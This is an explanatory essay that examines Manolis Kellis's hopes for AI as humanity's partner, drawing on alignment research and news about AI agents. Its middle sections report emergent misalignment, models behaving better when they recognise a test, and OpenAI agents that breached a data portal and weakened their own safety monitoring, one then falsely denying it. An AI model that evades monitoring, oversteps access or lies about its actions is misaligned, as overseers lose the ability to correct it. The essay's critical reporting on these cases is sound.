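But an adopted child arrives with the same emotions as any other child, including a need to attach to whoever looks after it. An AI has to learn its concern for people in training, where it can also learn things nobody intended. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with hidden security flaws, then asked it a set of questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, including statements that AI should enslave humans. Evans, an alignment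 researcher, discussed this effect, called emergent misalignment, with 80,000 Hours in 2026.

The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. The flawed code was the same, so the model had apparently learned something from the deception. Children learn in a similar way, noticing why adults do things as well as what they do.

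Another team that included Evans found that a model can pass on a preference through data that seem unrelated to it. They told one model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. This generally worked only if both models had started out as the same model, so the transfer is a little like inheritance between relatives. Values can pass from one model to another without genes, but developers can't yet be sure which values they are passing on.

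### AI as the mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, casts AI as the parent. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people could not keep a smarter AI submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, so he wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. He admitted he did not know how to do this.

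Hinton doesn't assume that AI will come to care about people, which makes his proposal more realistic than hoping for a grateful child. But maternal care in animals depends on circumstances, and a hamster with too many pups may eat some of them. And although a baby can get its mother up at night, it doesn't decide where the family lives. In Hinton's arrangement people might be safe, but they would no longer guide AI as Kellis hoped. Dalrymple expects something similar. He thinks catastrophe is unlikely, but calls it inevitable that biological humans will gradually lose power.

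Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton and wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to decide for themselves. In the forum discussion *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, one contributor suggested dropping family roles and designing AI for trust, repair and cooperation, without hierarchy or coercion. This suggestion comes closest to Kellis's idea of partnership, but it also leaves open who decides when people and AI disagree.

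### Neanderthals and wolves

Two stories Kellis told in 2020 are less encouraging about humans as partners. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he suggested that modern humans killed off the Neanderthals when they arrived in Europe. He said the Neanderthals were probably very useful but scary, because people first try to eliminate whatever almost resembles them. He added that the two groups had children together, and most people outside Africa carry roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA. Researchers disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared. Their populations were small and the climate was unstable, so violence may have played only a minor part.

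When Fridman said that wolves had worked out how to live with people, Kellis replied that the wolves may never have had a choice. People could have kept them captive, killed eight of every nine pups and bred only the mildest, which he thought would produce very mild animals within a few generations. An experiment Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959 suggests this can work. His team bred silver foxes from roughly the tamest tenth of each generation, and by the sixth generation some pups wagged their tails and whined for attention. However, the foxes came from fur farms and may already have been partly tame. Many researchers also think wolves began domestication themselves by scavenging near human camps.

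Kellis did not apply either story to AI, but both are relevant to the partnership he later hoped for. An AI that talks and reasons almost like a person could provoke the same hostility, and people who fear AI would make poor partners for it. People could also be in the Neanderthals' position, with AI as the more capable newcomer.

Breeding wolves is closer to how developers choose between versions of a model today. But wolves already lived in families and formed attachments, so breeders had instincts to work with that AI lacks. A pup also doesn't know that someone is judging its temperament, while language models sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, so developers could select models that are good at seeming mild. Even if the method worked perfectly, a wolf bred this way would be a strange template for an AI partner.

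### Guiding today's systems

Developers can already shape much of what AI does, but recent failures show that their control is incomplete. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had misbehaved. In June one agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

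Four days after the Fortune count, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Nineteen cases can't show how often agents misbehave without a count of all the tasks the agents carried out, and OpenAI chose which cases to publish. The monitoring failures are more serious for Kellis's argument than the number of cases, because people can't correct an AI if they don't know what it is doing.

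METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If AI surpasses people, as Kellis expects, limited ability will no longer keep the risk low, and people would have to rely on the training and safeguards that METR found less convincing.

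## 2025 and 2026: AI as partner and the next step of civilization

In January 2025, Kellis argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly every intellectual task that people can do, had arrived. He thought computers were quickly taking on physical tasks too. He made these claims in *The Revolutionary Potential of AI with CSAIL Professor Manolis Kellis*, a podcast episode from MIT CSAIL Alliances, the programme that connects his laboratory with companies. The directory Podcast Addict (2025) dates the episode to 4 January. Later that month, he discussed AI's growing lead over people on television, in Al Arabiya's *‘AI surpasses humans in many tasks’* (2025).

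### Whether AGI had arrived

The claim was premature when he made it. In March 2025, METR reported that the best models nearly always completed tasks, mostly in software, that took a skilled person less than four minutes, but completed fewer than one in ten that took more than about four hours. A lot of intellectual work, such as preparing a court case or designing a bridge, takes far longer.

For mental work, the claim looks much stronger now. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Each solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. AI systems have since found original proofs too. But the Olympiad's organisers chose the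 problems and knew that each had a solution, so the contest did not test the ability to choose a problem worth solving, which is a large part of a mathematician's job.

Physical tasks are further behind. Three months before the podcast, Tesla showed humanoid robots that served drinks and chatted with guests, but people were helping to control them remotely. Robots have improved since then, as Kellis expected, but the mess is different in every home, so a robot that can clean one kitchen may fail in another.

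The answer also depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That is stricter than Kellis's definition, because a job involves more than doing each of its tasks on request. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people keep redefining intelligence as AI improves. Sometimes they have good reason. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, until programs that could do nothing else became very good at it.

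Other academics have since agreed with Kellis. Two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist argued in *Nature* that some artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported. They don't require an AI to be perfect or to do everything, since no person meets that standard either. If they are right, Kellis was early and is now roughly right about clearly specified intellectual tasks.

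### Guardrails

Kellis also warned on the podcast against putting up too many guardrails, which fits his preference in 2023 for rules against particular harmful uses. A guardrail can be a law, a test that a company runs before releasing a model, or a model's refusal to answer. Each has drawbacks. For example, a model that won't discuss dangerous doses of a drug is little use to a hospital pharmacist.

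But his claim about AGI strengthens the case for some guardrails, because an AI that can do nearly every intellectual task can also help with nearly every crime that takes planning. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and expects at least as much from AI as Kellis does, told Stanford's business school that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies and wanted "smart regulation" that could keep pace with them (Stanford GSB, 2026). Some rules could also advance the transparency Kellis has called for, such as a law requiring companies to explain how their AI systems reach important decisions.

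### The Cyprus talk

In *AI Today, Tomorrow, and Beyond*, the slides for a September 2025 talk at the University of Cyprus, Kellis called AI the natural next step in the continuity of civilization. He also presented it as the next step in a much longer sequence, from physics through biology and cognition to consciousness.

AI can reasonably be seen as a continuation of civilization, since it grew out of writing, mathematics and computing. The longer sequence is harder to support, because Kellis put consciousness after cognition, while many researchers who study animals think that simple feelings such as pain may be much older than abstract reasoning. It is also unclear whether an AI would have to be conscious to count as the next step. Calling a step natural doesn't show that it is good or inevitable, and Kellis said in 2020 that human-like cognition might never have evolved.

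He promised that AI "will not destroy humanity" and would lift it "as our climbing partner". But he called current AI architectures limited and disconnected, and said AI still needed reasoning, an understanding of causes, fact-checking, transparency, fairness, common sense, creativity, empathy, efficiency and the ability to generalise. He thought the field was wrong to make people interact with AI only through language, to hide how it works and to leave people out of the loop.

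This seems inconsistent with what he had said in January, because it is hard to see how an AI that lacked reasoning and common sense could do nearly every intellectual task. The inconsistency may be partly because the slides mix material of different ages. Kellis described tools built on GPT-4 as "only a few weeks old", so he had probably written that passage in spring 2023, but he also mentioned Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in July 2025. He may also have meant that AGI exists but not yet in the form he wants. In a list of hopes for 2050, he described AGI as a collaboration between people and many AI systems whose workings can be inspected.

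Kellis began the talk with six crises: economic disruption, social fragmentation, cognitive decay, weakening institutions, geopolitical instability and disillusionment with technology. He said AI contributes to several of them. Under cognitive decay he listed cheating and shallow thinking, and under disillusionment he listed hallucinations, the false but confident-sounding statements that models produce. He expected some supposedly irreplaceable jobs to change or disappear. He still called AI the best hope of dealing with these problems, if developers improve it and societies manage the change well.

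He promised, without any such condition, that AI will not destroy humanity. His main argument was that people had faced greater challenges before and "always prevailed". Species that are about to die out have also survived every earlier challenge, so this record does not show that humanity will survive AI.

Kellis has presented this view in interviews and slides but apparently never in an essay, and he doesn't seem to have revised it publicly in 2026. This matters most for his historical arguments, which he gave in only a few words each.

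### Why an exponential always looks steep

Kellis told his audience in Cyprus that people had been riding an exponential for thousands of years, and that it always looks steeper next to us. The second point holds mathematically, because when a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period, each step adds more than all the earlier steps combined. The tenth step, for example, adds 512, while the first nine together add 511. In general, step *n* adds 2ⁿ⁻¹ and all the earlier steps together add 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1.

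The latest step is therefore always bigger than everything before it. Anyone who draws the curve, at any date, will see a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise in their own time. So steep recent progress in AI does not by itself show a break with the past.

A real break would be a change in the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale, growth at a constant rate makes a straight line, and a shorter doubling time bends the line upward. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry, so human growth has not followed a single exponential. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* attributes the acceleration to feedback, because growth also improves the means of growing. AI could shorten the doubling time again.

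Even steady doubling would be cause for concern, because each step is larger than the last. Suppose that schools, courts and governments can absorb up to 600 units of change in a period. In the example above, they would cope with the first ten steps, the largest of which is 512, but fail at the eleventh, which is 1,024. They could not have predicted this failure from their ten successes.

If their capacity doubled as well, they could keep up indefinitely. Some of that capacity might double, since AI can help people retrain, as Kellis hopes, and can help officials read documents. But legislatures still need time to debate, and a child still takes about two decades to grow up.

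### Farming and industry

Kellis wrote "Been there before" of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Those were the two great bends in the curve. If AI belongs with them, it is more than another step that looks steep from close up, which is in tension with the argument about exponentials. Two cases are also very few to generalise from.

Humanity came through both, but many of the people who lived through them did badly. Skeletons suggest that early farmers in many regions were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. In Britain, according to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Wages grew much faster after 1840, but by then someone who had started work at 20 in 1780 would have been 80.

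The next transition may leave less time to adjust. Hassabis told Stanford GSB that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and happen ten times faster. There would be a hundred times as much change per year, and Allen's sixty years would shrink to six. Over sixty years, a weaver's grandchildren could grow up expecting to do other work, but over six, the weavers would have to find other work themselves.

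Hassabis may be wrong about the speed. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* also compares AI in scale to the Industrial Revolution, but in its framework the pace at which people and organisations adopt new tools limits how fast society changes. Electric motors, for example, took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work to benefit from them. On this view, people would have more time to adapt, and the historical comparison would be more reassuring.

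Kellis's belief that AGI has arrived raises a different problem for the comparison. A spinning machine could not keep accounts or teach, so people who lost manual work could eventually move into jobs that needed their minds. If AI can do nearly every intellectual task and robots catch up on the physical ones, it is much less clear what work would be left for people to move into. Some customers might still prefer a human nurse or musician, but we can't infer from earlier revolutions how many such jobs there would be.

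The earlier revolutions also didn't produce machines that could work around their operators, as some of OpenAI's agents have done. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, but with nuclear technology for its risks, because the harm could be global and irreversible. He also sees AI as the continuation of fifty years of computing. These comparisons are compatible, so AI could be able to end civilization even if it is a natural continuation of it.

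### Brains and embeddings

Kellis gave his Cyprus audience another reason to think of AI as a relative, pointing to similarities between maps of brain activity and the embeddings of large language models. An embedding is a list of numbers that a learned model uses to represent a word, image or molecule, with similar things getting similar numbers. He wrote, "Maybe we're not that different after all", and added that the likeness was perhaps to be expected because people and models both learn from context.

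Learning from context works because related words turn up in similar places. "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "cup" and "hot", so a model predicts missing words better if it gives them similar numbers. Children also learn partly in this way, but they can use their senses too.

Ariel Goldstein, Uri Hasson and colleagues tested the likeness in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They recorded about 100 hours of everyday conversation from four people with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes on their brains as part of their treatment. The researchers fed the same conversations to Whisper, an OpenAI model that turns speech into text, and extracted its embeddings. For each electrode, they then looked for weights that would predict the brain's activity from the embedding of each word:

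*ŷ* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here the *x*'s are the numbers in the embedding, the *w*'s are the weights and *ŷ* is the predicted activity. The predictions remained accurate on conversations the researchers had not used to find the weights. Embeddings from the part of Whisper that processes speech sounds were the best match for brain areas involved in hearing and moving the mouth, while those from the part that produces words better matched language areas. Before people spoke, the language match came first and the speech match followed. When they listened, the order was reversed.

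This is good evidence that the embeddings capture something about how the brain handles language, at least in four patients. It doesn't show that the brain and the model do the same calculations, because the weights translate between them, and two very different systems that respond to the same words will have a good deal in common. A match may also have causes other than learning from context. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined brain data from earlier comparisons in which even untrained models, which had learned nothing from context, had seemed to resemble the brain. They found that sentence length and the position of each sentence in its passage could account for the untrained models' success.

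The likeness also concerns language, where Kellis already thought people and AI were closest. We can infer little from it about whether an AI has feelings or will care about its human partners.

### Mantis

Kellis's group is building its own version of the partnership in Mantis, a program that draws maps of information. It computes an embedding for each item in a collection and places similar items near one another. One map covers 3 million *New York Times* articles and another covers the 20,000 human proteins. A user can select a cluster and ask AI agents to analyse it. The agents write and run the code, and the program links their answers to the data behind them.

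Kellis designed it partly in response to chatbots. At a 2025 workshop, summarised in MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Key Takeaways 2025 CSAIL Alliances Annual Meeting* (2025), he complained that chatbots exclude people from creative work, make little use of human vision and give over-confident, over-simplified answers. A map at least lets a biologist notice an unusual group of patients that she would not have thought to ask about.

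Maps can also mislead, because an embedding often has hundreds of numbers, and squeezing them into two dimensions inevitably pushes some similar items apart and some different ones together. Users can see where an item appears on the map, but not necessarily why the model gave it those numbers, so Mantis is less transparent than the group's term "glass box" suggests. The group told MIT CSAIL Alliances that Mantis beats leading language models by more than 30% at finding, combining and organising information. This self-reported figure would be more informative with the names of the models and tests.

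The same group has built SPHINX, a team of AI agents that independently reads the literature, forms hypotheses, analyses data and recommends laboratory experiments. This could speed up the search for treatments, one of Kellis's main hopes for AI. It also gives scientists less to do in the part of research where he most wants them involved.
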